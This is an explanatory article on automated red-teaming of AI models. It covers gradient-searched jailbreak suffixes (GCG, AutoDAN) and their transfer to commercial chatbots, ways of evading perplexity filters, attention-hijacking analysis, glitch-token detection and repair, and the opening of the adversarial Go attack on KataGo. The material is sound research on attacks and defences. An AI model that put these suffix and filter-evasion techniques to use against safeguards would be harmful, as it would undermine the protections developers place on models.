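Fuzzing tends to miss errors of logic and design. A banking program that lets customers withdraw money from each other's accounts may run without crashing, so a fuzzer that looks for crashes would miss the error. A reviewer who knows what the program is for could spot it by reading the program's rules. In an interview with the University of Queensland, *'Father of fuzzing' says hackers shouldn’t get a free ride*, Miller calls fuzzing a perfect place to start but says programmers still need to do other serious testing. Csmith misses a narrower set of errors. It rarely catches a compiler that breaks an obscure rule of the C standard, because it doesn't generate programs that use those rules.

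The history of fuzzing supports the idea that some searches find failures people miss. Bugs remained in Unix programs despite heavy use, just as years of play had not exposed the weakness in KataGo. The inputs that caused crashes weren't always exotic. Miller and colleagues note that a user might type some of them by accident, and Yang and colleagues say unusual code is common in operating systems and in programs written by other programs.

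The comparison with software fuzzing is weaker for recognizing failures. A language model will reply to almost any string, so random text hardly ever causes anything as clear as a crash. Whether the reply is harmful is often a matter of opinion, as the disagreement between Anthropic's crowdworkers and reviewers showed. A suffix search avoids most of this difficulty by fixing the target words in advance, but it can then find only failures that begin with those words or something close to them.

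Miller's students could trace many of their crashes to a particular line of code and suggest a correction, often a simple check on input length. A neural network seldom has one faulty line, so its developers usually have to retrain it on examples of the failure and then test whether this also fixes the failure on inputs they didn't include.

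## Gibberish suffixes and gradient search over tokens

The programs that build gibberish suffixes developed from a method for finding damaging typos. Text is made of separate units, so an attacker can't alter it gradually, as one can slightly brighten a photograph, to push a model towards a wrong answer. The attacker has to swap one character or token for another, and testing every possible swap takes a separate run of the model for each. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) avoided most of those runs by estimating the effect of every swap from a single gradient.

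They tested it on a program that sorted news stories by topic. In a story about Soweto, changing the last letter of "mood" to a capital P moved the label from "World", at 57% confidence, to "Sci/Tech", at 95%. By changing up to a tenth of the characters, the method made the classifier confidently mislabel more than 90% of the stories. People's accuracy at sorting the stories fell by less than two percentage points when the stories were altered. The changes resembled typing errors that anyone might make by accident.

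### From typos to universal triggers

A typo of this kind works on one text. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019), Wallace, Feng and colleagues looked for a few words that would mislead a model on any text. Their search averaged the gradient over a batch of examples, so it favoured swaps that helped on many of them. Three unrelated words, one an actor's surname, cut a sentiment classifier's accuracy on positive film reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. The researchers had banned sentiment words because the search could otherwise have returned an obvious insult. Longer triggers did more damage. In a 2023 follow-up, *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?*, ten tokens cut another classifier's accuracy from 89.2% to 0.4%.

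Some of these failures had ordinary causes. One task was to decide whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. Putting "nobody" in front of the second sentence made one model label 99.43% of the sentences that did follow as contradictions. Wallace and colleagues checked the training data and found that "nobody" was more strongly associated with contradiction than any other word. They then used word counts instead of a gradient to pick words with a similar association, and these worked too. For example, "no" reduced one model's accuracy to 2.26% on sentences that did follow.

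The triggers for other models were harder to explain. Word associations only partly explained why triggers fooled a question-answering system. Six nonsensical tokens led the smallest version of GPT-2 to produce explicitly racist text in 63 of 100 samples, and the same tokens had a similar effect on a larger version.

The same kind of gradient search can also produce gibberish when the goal is to make a model more accurate. *AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) used it to find words that help a language model classify film reviews. The best prompt for the model RoBERTa followed each review with "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally" and a blank for the model to fill. It gave 91.4% accuracy, compared with 85.2% for a prompt the researchers wrote themselves, "this movie was".

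### Why the search has to check its estimates

A small example with invented numbers shows how one step works. Suppose a sentiment classifier reads "A warm and funny film" with the word "the" in front, and gives a 10% probability that the review is negative. The search tries to replace "the" with a word that raises this probability. It does so by lowering a number called the loss:

loss = −ln P(negative) = −ln 0.10 ≈ 2.30.

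Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers or more, but two are enough here. Let the embedding of "the" be (0.2, 0.1) and the gradient of the loss at that point be (−0.8, 0.5). Raising the first number a little would lower the loss, and raising the second would increase it. The estimated effect of a swap is

estimated change = (new embedding − old embedding) · gradient.

For "teapot", with the embedding (2.2, −0.3), this gives

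2.0 × (−0.8) + (−0.4) × 0.5 = −1.8.

The search does the same for every word in the vocabulary, keeps the three words with the best estimates, and runs the classifier on each.

| Replacement | Embedding | Estimated change in loss | Measured P(negative) | Measured change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| teapot | (2.2, −0.3) | −1.8 | 8% | +0.22 |
| gravel | (1.2, −0.5) | −1.1 | 25% | −0.92 |
| violin | (0.7, −0.1) | −0.5 | 18% | −0.59 |

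"Teapot" has the best estimate but makes the attack worse. The gradient gives the slope of the loss at the embedding of "the", and the slope may be quite different as far away as "teapot". "Gravel" has a more modest estimate but performs best when tested, so the search keeps it. Since the classifier still labels the review positive, the search then computes a new gradient and starts again.

Estimates for the whole vocabulary take about as much computation as running the model forwards once and backwards once, while measurements take one run per word. The search therefore uses the estimates to draw up a shortlist and measurements to choose from it. The shortlist doesn't have to be very accurate. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) replaced the gradient with a prediction of it, kept the measurements, and got similar success rates against chatbots.

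### The suffix search of 2023

Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG, is the method Zou and colleagues built from these parts to attack chatbots. Its target is an opening for the reply, such as "Sure, here is" followed by a restatement of the request. If the target consists of tokens *t*₁ to *t*ₙ, the program looks for the suffix with the lowest

loss = −log *p*(target | request, suffix) = −Σ log *p*(*t*ᵢ | request, suffix, *t*₁ … *t*ᵢ₋₁).

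The researchers aimed for an opening in which the model agreed and restated the request, because they expected a model that had begun by agreeing to carry on. If they had aimed for a complete harmful answer, the program would have had to force one particular answer out of many possible ones. Aiming only for "Sure" would have been too loose, because a suffix could achieve that by changing the subject and asking for a joke. Restating the request ties the agreement to the original question.

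The program runs as follows:

1. Start with a suffix of 20 placeholder tokens.
2. Compute the gradient at all 20 positions and list the 256 most promising replacements for each, which makes 5,120 possible swaps.
3. Pick 512 of those swaps at random, run the model on each resulting suffix and measure the loss.
4. Keep the suffix with the lowest loss and return to step 2, for 500 steps in all.

Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows 640,000 single swaps at each step, so the program measures fewer than one in a thousand.

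To find one suffix that works on many requests, the researchers summed the losses for 25 requests, adding each new request only after the suffix worked on the earlier ones. They could also sum losses across several models. One suffix built for Llama-2-7B-Chat worked on 84% of 100 requests not used in the search, compared with 35% for AutoPrompt. This advantage disappeared on Vicuna-7B, a model with weaker safeguards, where both methods reached 98%.

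The results on commercial models attracted the most attention. Zou and colleagues tried several suffixes on each of the 388 test requests and counted a request as a success if any suffix worked. The success rates in their table are 86.6% for GPT-3.5, 46.9% for GPT-4, 66.0% for PaLM-2 and 2.1% for Claude 2, although their text gives somewhat higher figures for the two GPT models. Vicuna was trained partly on ChatGPT's answers, and they suggest that this may explain why suffixes built on it worked so well on GPT models. They also found that a longer search could make a suffix less effective on other models. In one run, success on those models rose for roughly the first half of the 500 steps and then began to fall, as the suffix became too specialized to the models used in the search.

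### Later doubts about transfer

*Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (2024) found transfer much less dependable. Suffixes carried over to some open models, such as MPT-7B-Chat, but not to models trained on preferences between answers, such as Llama 2 and Gemma. Suffixes built on the smaller Llama 2 chat model failed on the larger one, and vice versa. Two of three suffixes built on both Llama 2 models got no harmful responses even from those models.

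This doesn't directly contradict the 84% on Llama 2. GCG picks its candidates partly at random, so one run can produce a powerful suffix and the next a useless one. For the commercial models, Zou and colleagues reported the better of their two Vicuna suffixes, which shows what a suffix can do rather than what a typical run would produce. The 2024 paper claims only that GCG doesn't reliably find transferable suffixes for preference-trained models, not that none exist. A few failed GCG runs are therefore weak evidence that a model is safe.

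### Do the suffixes have to be gibberish?

The loss in GCG measures one thing, the probability of the target. As *A Closer Look at Adversarial Suffix Learning for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2025) points out, it includes nothing that would make the suffix fluent. Readable strings are also extremely rare. Suppose that at each position 100 of 32,000 tokens would continue a phrase sensibly. The share of 20-token strings that are readable throughout would then be

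(100 ÷ 32,000)²⁰ ≈ 10⁻⁵⁰.

A search that does not favor readable strings will almost never produce one, though it may keep a readable fragment that happens to lower the loss.

*Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* tested random suffixes as a control and found that adding gibberish alone did not explain the success of the optimized suffixes.

Unreadable suffixes are easy to spot with a measure called perplexity, which shows how surprising a language model finds a text. For a text of *N* tokens,

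perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁ … *x*ᵢ₋₁)).

If the model gives every token in a prompt a probability of 1 in 20, the prompt's perplexity is 20. A filter can reject any prompt whose perplexity is above a chosen limit. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) tested one filter that scores the whole prompt and another that scores ten tokens at a time, so that the ordinary text in a long request doesn't mask a short run of gibberish. GCG had trouble producing suffixes that both worked and passed the filters.

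The filters also rejected about one in ten ordinary prompts. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a Google report, says such false alarms are likely because code, web addresses and mathematics can also have high perplexity. *Adversarial Suffix Filtering*, a 2025 defence, instead trains a model to recognize and remove suffixes. Its developers reasoned that because other researchers had taught a language model to write working suffixes, the suffixes must follow some pattern that another model could learn to detect, though they look random.

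An attacker who knows about a perplexity filter can add perplexity to the loss. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024) demonstrated this with a harmless goal, getting a model to output the forbidden word "purple". A filter perfectly separated ordinary GCG suffixes from natural prompts. When the researchers adapted the search to the filter, the new prompts had lower perplexity than the natural ones.

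Low perplexity means that a model can predict the text well, which doesn't guarantee that the text makes sense to a person. But some methods do produce readable text. *AutoDAN* (2023) combines the gradient with the model's predictions of the next token. The researchers built suffixes on Vicuna-7B and tested them on GPT-3.5 behind a perplexity filter, which blocked every GCG suffix and none of AutoDAN's. AutoDAN got past GPT-3.5's own safeguards in 66.1% of attempts, and the rate on GPT-4 was 29.4%. *Logit-Gap Steering* (2025) reported working suffixes with a median perplexity of 23, compared with 29,885 for GCG's.

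The gibberish comes largely from how the researchers set up the search. A search that rewards readable text can find readable attacks, so at least some of these failures don't require gibberish. This weakens the argument that human testers miss these failures because no meaningful sentence could trigger them.

Human testers might still miss the readable versions, because a string can be fluent and still be an odd thing to write. *LinkPrompt* (2024) produced natural-sounding triggers for text classifiers, but each trigger had to work on every input, so it was unrelated to the text around it. Requiring word swaps to preserve meaning can also remove most of the attacks. When Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed only swaps between words of similar meaning, they could fool a sentiment classifier on just 2% of the reviews it had classified correctly. These comparisons also don't establish that readable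 and unreadable suffixes exploit the same weakness.

### What a suffix does just before the reply

Researchers can investigate this weakness by examining the model's internal activations. Before a chatbot processes a message, the software around it adds a few fixed tokens that mark where the user's turn ends and the reply begins. The model's attention mechanism lets the activations at each token draw on those at earlier tokens, so by the time the model starts its reply, the activations at these fixed tokens have drawn on both the request and the suffix.

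Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, found that successful GCG suffixes have an unusually large influence at this point. They built 1,200 suffixes on Gemma2-2B, a small open model, using a single harmful request for each. They combined these suffixes with 741 requests to make nearly 900,000 prompts. Most suffixes worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the best worked on between 20% and 60%. They call this percentage a suffix's universality.

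To find out how the suffix influences the reply, the researchers sampled 1,000 successful attacks and blocked attention from the suffix to different parts of the text that followed. Almost every attack failed when they blocked attention to the fixed tokens before the reply, but attacks only occasionally failed when they blocked attention to the words of the reply. The suffix does more than get the model to start with a few agreeable words such as "Sure". When the researchers supplied that opening themselves, blocking attention to the fixed tokens still stopped most attacks.

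They also ran the test in the other direction. They took 300 pairs of a successful and a failed attack that made the same request, and copied the attention output at the fixed tokens from the successful attack into the failed one. Most of the failed attacks then succeeded. Both experiments are good evidence that the influence at the fixed tokens makes the attacks succeed, since changing it in either direction changes the outcome.

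The researchers measured the size of this influence with what they call a dominance score. If **y** is the total output of attention at the last fixed token in a given layer, and **s** is the part contributed by the suffix, then

dominance = (**s** · **y**) ÷ (**y** · **y**).

The scores of all the tokens add up to 1. In the upper half of the network, GCG suffixes scored at least 1.5 times as high as random text, formatting instructions and hand-written attacks, while the harmful request's score shrank. In some layers the suffix supplied nearly all of the output. The request contributed very little at the point where the reply began.

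More universal suffixes generally had higher scores. Across 350 suffixes, the rank correlation at layer 20 was 0.55, where 1 would mean identical rankings. This leaves a lot unexplained, but the correlation persisted even among prompts that the model had refused, so the score was not simply a by-product of success.

Based on this finding, the researchers also tested a defence that weakened the strongest 1% of attention links from the user's text to the fixed tokens by 90%. On prompts where about 60% of attacks had worked, the success rate fell to 9% for Gemma 2, 16% for Qwen2.5 and 24% for Llama 3.1. The models' scores on general tests fell by about two percentage points or less. Rewarding attention during the search produced suffixes that worked on more requests, although the gain was small for Qwen2.5.

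Most of this analysis concerns one small model and one attack method. It measures how much the suffix contributes, but doesn't explain what that contribution represents or how a particular gibberish string gains so much influence. Hand-written attacks seem to work partly through the same mechanism, since they also produced strong, though lower, scores and gave the search a head start when used as its starting point. The difference between gibberish and a human attack may therefore be partly one of degree. *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (Wagle, Uddin and colleagues, 2026) doesn't settle the matter. It tested 30 hand-written attacks on Llama 2, but only four succeeded, and switching off the three most important internal features in each case stopped none of them.

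### Gradient search in 2026

Gradient search over tokens remains an active field, but researchers no longer regard GCG as a dependable way to attack every model. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), which chose attacks to suit the defences it was trying to break, used GCG on only one. It calls gradient methods brittle because the gradient describes smooth changes to embeddings, while the result has to be actual tokens. *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* (2026) still describes reliable, coherent automated attacks across different models as "a formidable challenge", and gives the same reason.

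Cost is another problem. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) calls gradient methods generally inefficient. With the settings Zou and colleagues used, a suffix for 25 requests and two models could need as many as

512 × 500 × 25 × 2 = 12.8 million measurements.

Outsiders don't have a closed model's weights, so they have to search for suffixes on an open model and hope that these also work on the closed one. The closed model's developer can search it directly. The transfer rates from 2023 are weak evidence about current commercial models, and they don't rule out such suffixes in those models.

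The algorithms continue to improve, and *Claudini* (2026) reports that AI agents can now make some of the improvements, mostly by recombining and tuning existing methods.

Some searches don't need gradients if the target returns probabilities. In *FlipJev*, Liu, Wang and Xiao (2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that chooses between fixed answers and gives a probability for each. They first tried common prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in the text a model is supposed to judge. None changed a correct answer in 10,240 tests. They then ran a search that altered a short suffix and kept the versions that moved Jev's probabilities towards the wrong answer. The suffix could not mention the subject of the question, so the right answer stayed the same.

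The search produced one suffix for each of ten sets of documents. On documents the search had not used, these suffixes reversed Jev's answer 43% of the time on average, with rates from 10% to 67% depending on the set. A neutral note of the same kind changed no answers. The prompt injections were fixed in advance, whereas the search revised its suffixes using feedback, which may explain some of the difference. A person who could see how the probabilities changed after each attempt might also have done better than the standard injections.

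## Glitch tokens and the search of a model's vocabulary

A suffix search can test only a tiny share of the possible strings, but a single-token search can test every token in a model's vocabulary. Even the large vocabulary of Gemma 4, an open Google model from 2026, has only 262,144 tokens. Some tokens cause failures on their own because of how developers build vocabularies.

### How a token misses its training

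Developers usually build the tokenizer separately from the model, using a smaller body of text. In the most common method, byte-pair encoding, a program starts with single bytes, the units in which computers store characters. It finds the most frequent pair of neighbouring pieces, joins them into a new token, and repeats this until the vocabulary reaches its set size. Common words get their own tokens this way, and so does any other string that the text repeats often enough.

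Land and Bartolo traced several odd tokens in StarCoder2, an open model for writing code, to single documents. One document, a list of answers to the word game Wordle, left Swiss German words in the vocabulary. Joining short pieces into longer tokens also leaves fragments in the vocabulary. The GPT-2 tokenizer has a token for the username "TheNitromeFan" and another for "TheNitrome", an intermediate piece that it doesn't use when the full name appears.

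The model then learns from other text, which may rarely or never contain these strings. In most models, a token's input embedding learns something only when the token appears in the training text. Otherwise it stays near its starting value or shrinks through weight decay, a routine that pulls weights slightly towards zero at each training step. Suppose weight decay removes 0.001% of an embedding per step. After 500,000 steps without the token, the share of the embedding that remains is

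(1 − 0.00001)⁵⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ e⁻⁵ ≈ 0.7%.

Every neglected token ends up with nearly the same embedding, so the model has little to tell them apart by.

Land and Bartolo's comparisons of open models support this explanation. GPT-NeoX's developers trained its tokenizer and model on the same text, and only 10 of its tokens failed Land and Bartolo's tests. OLMo uses much the same tokenizer but different training text, and about 175 of its tokens failed. For OLMo, Land and Bartolo also knew how often each token had appeared in training, and these counts closely matched what they saw in the embeddings.

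### The accident that exposed SolidGoldMagikarp

Rumbelow and Watkins came across tokens such as " SolidGoldMagikarp" while developing a way to generate prompts that produce a chosen output. *solidgoldmagikarp plus prompt generation* reports that these tokens lay nearest to the centres of some groups of embeddings but rarely belonged to those groups. Many of them lay close to the average of all the embeddings, though Rumbelow and Watkins had first guessed, wrongly, that they had the smallest embeddings.

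The researchers then asked an early GPT-3 model to repeat the strings, at a setting that should make it always choose the most probable next token. Some replies were evasive, some spelled out an unrelated word and some were insults. When asked to repeat " guiActiveUn", the model replied "You are not a robot" about as often as "You are a banana". The researchers guessed that several replies were almost equally probable, so tiny rounding errors decided between them. ChatGPT at first repeated " Smartstocks" as "Followers" and a couple of weeks later as "406". Eventually, its reply ended after the opening quotation mark.

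Their scan of the whole vocabulary left a few thousand suspicious tokens. They gave these to ChatGPT in lists of 50, which reduced the number to 374. They considered about 133 "truly weird" and the other 241 "merely confused". The confused ones were often parts of familiar words, such as "ysics", which ChatGPT repeated as "physics". A person could easily make that mistake by assuming the string was a typo.

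Rumbelow and Watkins had found, by accident, strings they would probably never have typed, and this gave them a reason to test the rest of the vocabulary. GPT-2 dates from 2019, so someone could have run a similar scan years earlier, but Rumbelow and Watkins describe the failure as previously undocumented.

### A shortlist from the weights

Land and Bartolo turned the search for glitch tokens into a routine check. They first set aside tokens they could not test automatically, such as fragments of characters and tokens that the tokenizer never produces from ordinary text. They then used the model's weights to estimate which tokens were under-trained, took the 2% of the vocabulary most likely to be so, and tested whether the model could repeat each one.

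For most models the indicator is the length of the input embedding. Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens, each with an embedding of two numbers, and we shortlist the two with the shortest embeddings. The length of the embedding (0.9, 1.2) is

√(0.9² + 1.2²) = 1.5.

The model then gets three prompts that make a normal token very likely to come next, such as a long list of examples in which a device repeats its input. If the model gives the token a probability below 1% on all three prompts, the token counts as under-trained. The numbers here are invented.

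| Token | Embedding | Length | Shortlisted? | Highest probability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| river | (0.9, 1.2) | 1.50 | No | Not tested | Presumed normal |
| zymurgy | (0.12, 0.16) | 0.20 | Yes | 91% | Normal |
| xqStoreId | (0.03, 0.04) | 0.05 | Yes | 0.3% | Under-trained |

"Zymurgy", a rare word for brewing science, has a short embedding, but it passes the repetition test because it appeared in the training data often enough for the model to repeat it.

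Some models use the same embeddings for reading tokens and for predicting them. Training then changes every embedding at every step, because the model also learns which tokens not to predict. Tokens that are never the right answer all move in a similar direction, so Land and Bartolo compare directions instead of lengths. For an embedding **e** and the average embedding **u** of tokens known to be unused, the indicator is

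distance = 1 − (**e** · **u**) ÷ (|**e**| |**u**|).

A small distance makes the token suspicious.

Testing only the shortlisted tokens saves a lot of work and misses few failures. When Land and Bartolo tested all 49,575 eligible tokens in OLMo, 191 failed. The shortlist of 993 tokens contained 175 of them, or 92%.

Outsiders can't compute the indicator for a closed model, but they can test the model on suspect tokens found in an open model with the same tokenizer. In 2024, Land and Bartolo put such tokens in a list of passwords and asked chatbots to reformat the list without changing the passwords. OpenAI's models older than GPT-4o got many of the passwords wrong. Some suspect tokens from Claude 2's tokenizer caused errors in Claude 2.1, but none did in Claude 3, which appears to use a different tokenizer.

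### Clustering, activations and gradients

Other researchers have tried to find more glitch tokens without testing the whole vocabulary. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, examined 7,895 glitch tokens from seven models. They counted a token as a glitch if a model failed to repeat it, spell it or give its length. Many of these tokens had similar embeddings, so they built GlitchHunter, which links each token to its 50 nearest neighbours and divides the network into clusters. It tests 5% of each cluster and discards clusters where nothing fails, then regroups the remaining tokens and repeats the process until no more are discarded.

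In *GlitchProber*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024) found that glitch tokens produced unusual activations in Llama 2, especially in the later layers. Their program labels a sample of tokens by testing them, trains a simple classifier on their activations, and uses it to screen the rest of the vocabulary.

GlitchMiner uses gradients. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *GlitchMiner*, ask a model to repeat a token and measure its uncertainty about the answer as entropy:

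entropy = −Σ *p*(*v*) ln *p*(*v*),

where *p*(*v*) is the probability of each possible next token *v*. Near-certainty gives an entropy close to 0, while an even spread over 100 tokens gives ln 100 ≈ 4.6. The program estimates from the gradient which nearby tokens would raise the entropy, tests the best eight, and continues from the one with the highest measured entropy. It considers only the 32 nearest neighbours at each step, which avoids the problem that made "teapot" look like a good replacement in the earlier example.

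| Method | Access needed | Reported cost | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and Bartolo | Embeddings | Tests 2% of the vocabulary | Found 175 of 191 failing tokens in OLMo |
| GlitchHunter | Embeddings | About 83 minutes per model, against 365 for a full scan | 99.44% of flagged tokens were glitches; it found 63.20% of all glitches |
| GlitchProber | Activations and a labelled sample | About 40% less time than earlier methods | F1 score of 0.86 |
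| GlitchMiner | Gradients | Eight tests per step | 612 glitches in 1,000 guesses, on average |

GlitchHunter's time of 83 minutes is the average of the times that Li and colleagues list for eight models; the average they print, 72 minutes, seems to be an arithmetic error. The F1 score combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1, and GlitchHunter's averages would give about 0.77. The two scores come from tests on different models, so they are only roughly comparable.

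Wu and colleagues compared three of the methods on the same ten models. In 1,000 guesses, Land and Bartolo's method found 553.9 glitch tokens on average, nearly as many as GlitchMiner, and it found more than GlitchMiner on Llama 3.1. GlitchHunter found only 40.9, which is hard to reconcile with its reported accuracy of over 99%, even allowing for Wu and colleagues' stricter test, which counted a token only if it failed on three different repetition prompts. Given these results, Land and Bartolo's indicator looks like a good first choice, since it is also simple and needs no gradients.

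### How common are glitch tokens now?

Estimates of how many glitch tokens a model has depend heavily on the test. Land and Bartolo confirmed 20 under-trained tokens in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. For the chat version of that model, GlitchMiner found 532 glitch tokens in 2,000 guesses, and Li and colleagues' figures imply about 2,300. Zhang and colleagues counted 6,425, a fifth of the vocabulary. They used only a repetition task, yet found more than Li and colleagues did with three tasks. Li and colleagues showed the model worked examples before each question, which may explain part of the difference.

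Many tokens on the longer lists can't be undertrained. Li and colleagues found that their glitch tokens made up more than 2% of the text in three collections of instructions and chatbot conversations. One larger Llama 2 model repeated the German word "wurden" as "werden", although both are common verb forms. Behavioural tests also catch ordinary copying and counting mistakes, whereas examining the weights is a more direct way to find undertrained embeddings.

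In October 2026, Tang and colleagues reported tests of every token in ten open models, using the same three tasks as Li and colleagues.

| Model | Vocabulary | Failed any task | Failed repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 262,144 | 13.75% | 8.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 248,320 | 11.86% | 6.8% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 154,880 | 13.20% | 7.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 128,256 | 12.38% | 7.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 128,256 | 17.17% | 9.1% |

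These rates do not show that the problem has grown since Land and Bartolo's estimate of 0.1% to 1%, because Tang and colleagues counted a token as a glitch if the model failed just once to repeat it exactly. They also switched off Qwen's step-by-step reasoning, which might have helped it count and spell. The two Llama models share a vocabulary, but the larger one fails less often, so the tokenizer alone does not determine which tokens cause trouble.

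Glitch tokens cause failures in realistic tasks. Tang and colleagues took 2,000 glitch tokens from each of five models and asked the models to answer questions about the tokens, copy them and complete code containing them. For 70.7% of the tokens, the model failed at least one of these tasks.

### Preventing and repairing them

Land and Bartolo recommend building the tokenizer from text that resembles the model's training data, and processing both the same way. They also suggest checking for undertrained tokens after a small training run, while the vocabulary is still easy to change.

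Developers could stop a finished model's tokenizer from producing a glitch token by deleting the rule that joins the token's last two pieces. Tang and colleagues found that this fixed 36.82% of glitch tokens in Llama 3.1 8B and 40.73% in Qwen3.8-27B, but raised the overall failure rate in both. In Qwen, for example, "rastructure" is a glitch token, but the tokenizer also uses it to build the normal word "Infrastructure". Deleting the rule split "Infrastructure" into three tokens and made the model fail on it.

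GlitchPatch avoids this by letting the tokenizer finish and then replacing only the glitch token. It looks for other ways to divide the same string into normal tokens, ranks them, and tests up to eight on the model. It keeps the best one only if the model also passes a separate set of prompts. Inputs without a listed glitch token reach the model unchanged.

On the ten models, GlitchPatch fixed an average of 85.10% of glitch tokens and cut the failure rate from 14.88% to 2.27%. Of three competing methods, one that trains a small addition to the model fixed 70.73%, one that edits the embeddings fixed 58.39%, and GlitchProber, which can also correct activations, fixed 24.63%. Zhang and colleagues reported about twice that rate for GlitchProber, 50.06%, on a different set of models. GlitchPatch's developers ran this comparison themselves, and others have had little time to check it.

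A token counts as fixed once the model passes the repetition, spelling and length tests, but it can still cause errors. On the more realistic tasks, GlitchPatch raised average accuracy only from 45.2% to 67.8%. It also can't help when a string can't be divided into tokens any other way, as with 5% of Qwen's glitch tokens. Developers have to rebuild the list of replacements whenever they change the model's weights, and rebuilding it took between about 20 minutes and two hours on eight processors.

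### What a complete scan leaves out

Testing every token in Qwen3.8-27B's vocabulary on three tasks takes 744,960 prompts, or about 12 minutes at 1,000 prompts a second. A developer could do this before every release. Outsiders can do the same if they know the vocabulary, as Rumbelow and Watkins did with GPT-3.

A complete scan tests every token, but with only a few questions each. A model might repeat "fortawesome" correctly and still describe the wrong product when asked about it. Land and Bartolo acknowledge that some tokens pass their repetition test but can still cause errors.

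Testing every combination of tokens would take too long. At the same speed, with one prompt for each combination, testing every pair of tokens in Qwen's vocabulary would take about two years, and testing every group of three about 485,000 years. Testing tokens one at a time doesn't show how they behave together. GlitchPatch builds its replacements only from tokens that passed all three tests on their own, but it also uses data on how often neighbouring pairs fail. When Tang and colleagues removed that data, the share of Qwen's glitch tokens that GlitchPatch fixed fell from 87.50% to 81.73%.

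## The cyclic-group exploit against Go programs

A search for gibberish suffixes or glitch tokens tests one input at a time. An attacker in a board game has to lead the other player into trouble over a hundred moves or more, so the search has to find a whole strategy. Wang and colleagues ran such a search against KataGo in 2022 and 2023.

### The rules, and how KataGo chooses a move

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a board of 19 by 19 points. The empty points directly next to a stone are its liberties. Connected stones of one colour form a group and share their liberties, and the opponent captures the group by filling the last one. A group is alive, or safe from capture, if it encloses two separate empty spaces, called eyes, because the opponent can't fill both at once. When two groups without eyes surround each other, the one with more liberties usually wins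 the race to capture. Two passes in a row end the game.

KataGo's neural network has two main outputs. The policy gives each possible move a probability, and the value estimates the chance of winning. Playing straight from the policy, KataGo is about as strong as a weak professional. It normally also looks ahead with a tree search, which consists of many short explorations called visits. Each visit follows a line of play until it reaches a position that the search has not yet examined, and the network evaluates that position. When it is KataGo's turn in a position *x*, the search follows the move *c* with the highest

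score = *V*(*c*) + α · *P*(*c*) · √(*N*(*x*) − 1) ÷ (1 + *N*(*c*)).

*V*(*c*) is the average estimate for the positions examined after that move, *P*(*c*) is the policy's probability for the move, and α is a constant. *N*(*x*) and *N*(*c*) are the numbers of positions examined so far from *x* and *c* onwards.

Suppose α is 1 and *N*(*x*) is 101. Move A has an average estimate of 0.60, a probability of 0.50 and 80 examined positions. Move B has 0.55, 0.30 and 15. The scores are

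A: 0.60 + 0.50 × 10 ÷ 81 ≈ 0.66,
B: 0.55 + 0.30 × 10 ÷ 16 ≈ 0.74.

The next visit goes to B, which looks slightly worse but has had fewer visits. Both terms depend on the network, so if the network is badly wrong about a position, the search may visit mostly the wrong moves.

KataGo learned by playing against itself. Its network learned to predict the moves that its search favored (the policy) and the winner of the game (the value). Training took the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on one V100, a graphics processor common in AI training at the time. It included few positions that KataGo did not tend to create.

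### Training an opponent against a frozen program

Wang and colleagues kept most of this training routine but replaced one of the two players with a fixed copy of KataGo, the victim. They call the method victim-play. The other player, the adversary, started with random weights and learned only from its own turns, because learning from KataGo's turns as well would have taught it to imitate KataGo.

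The adversary ran its own tree search, usually with 600 visits per move. In ordinary self-play, a program can predict its opponent's replies with its own network, since the opponent is a copy of itself. The adversary was playing KataGo instead, so at each of KataGo's turns the search drew a move from KataGo's policy. This left out KataGo's search and therefore underestimated KataGo's strength. The researchers also tried simulating KataGo's full search at every such turn, but against a victim using 4,096 visits this multiplies the adversary's computation by roughly 4,096.

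A network with random weights loses practically every game against a strong program, and constant losses give it little to learn from. The adversary therefore learned to predict details such as which player would own each point at the end, which it could do even in lost games. It also started against weak victims. KataGo's developers had published networks from every stage of its training, and the adversary moved to a stronger one each time its win rate passed a threshold, at first 50% and later 75%. In the longer of the two main runs, it played 28 victims in turn, from a small early network without search to the strongest network with 131,072 visits per move.

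The researchers didn't specify what kind of mistake the adversary should look for, so it could use any legal way of winning. The first one it found disappointed many Go players.

### A win that depended on the scoring rule

The first adversary secures one corner of the board and lets KataGo dominate the rest. It leaves some weak stones scattered in KataGo's area and passes. KataGo passes too, which ends the game. The researchers scored their games under a version of the Tromp-Taylor rules, which computer programs often use because scoring with them requires no human judgement. Under these rules, an empty area counts for a player only if it borders no stones of the other colour. Because of the scattered stones, most of KataGo's territory doesn't count, and the adversary wins with its corner.

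The adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, after 20.4 V100 GPU-days of training, or 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. But two people finishing such a game would normally agree that the adversary's scattered stones could not avoid capture, remove them and declare KataGo the winner. Some observers suggested that KataGo passed because it had learned or been configured to follow human customs.

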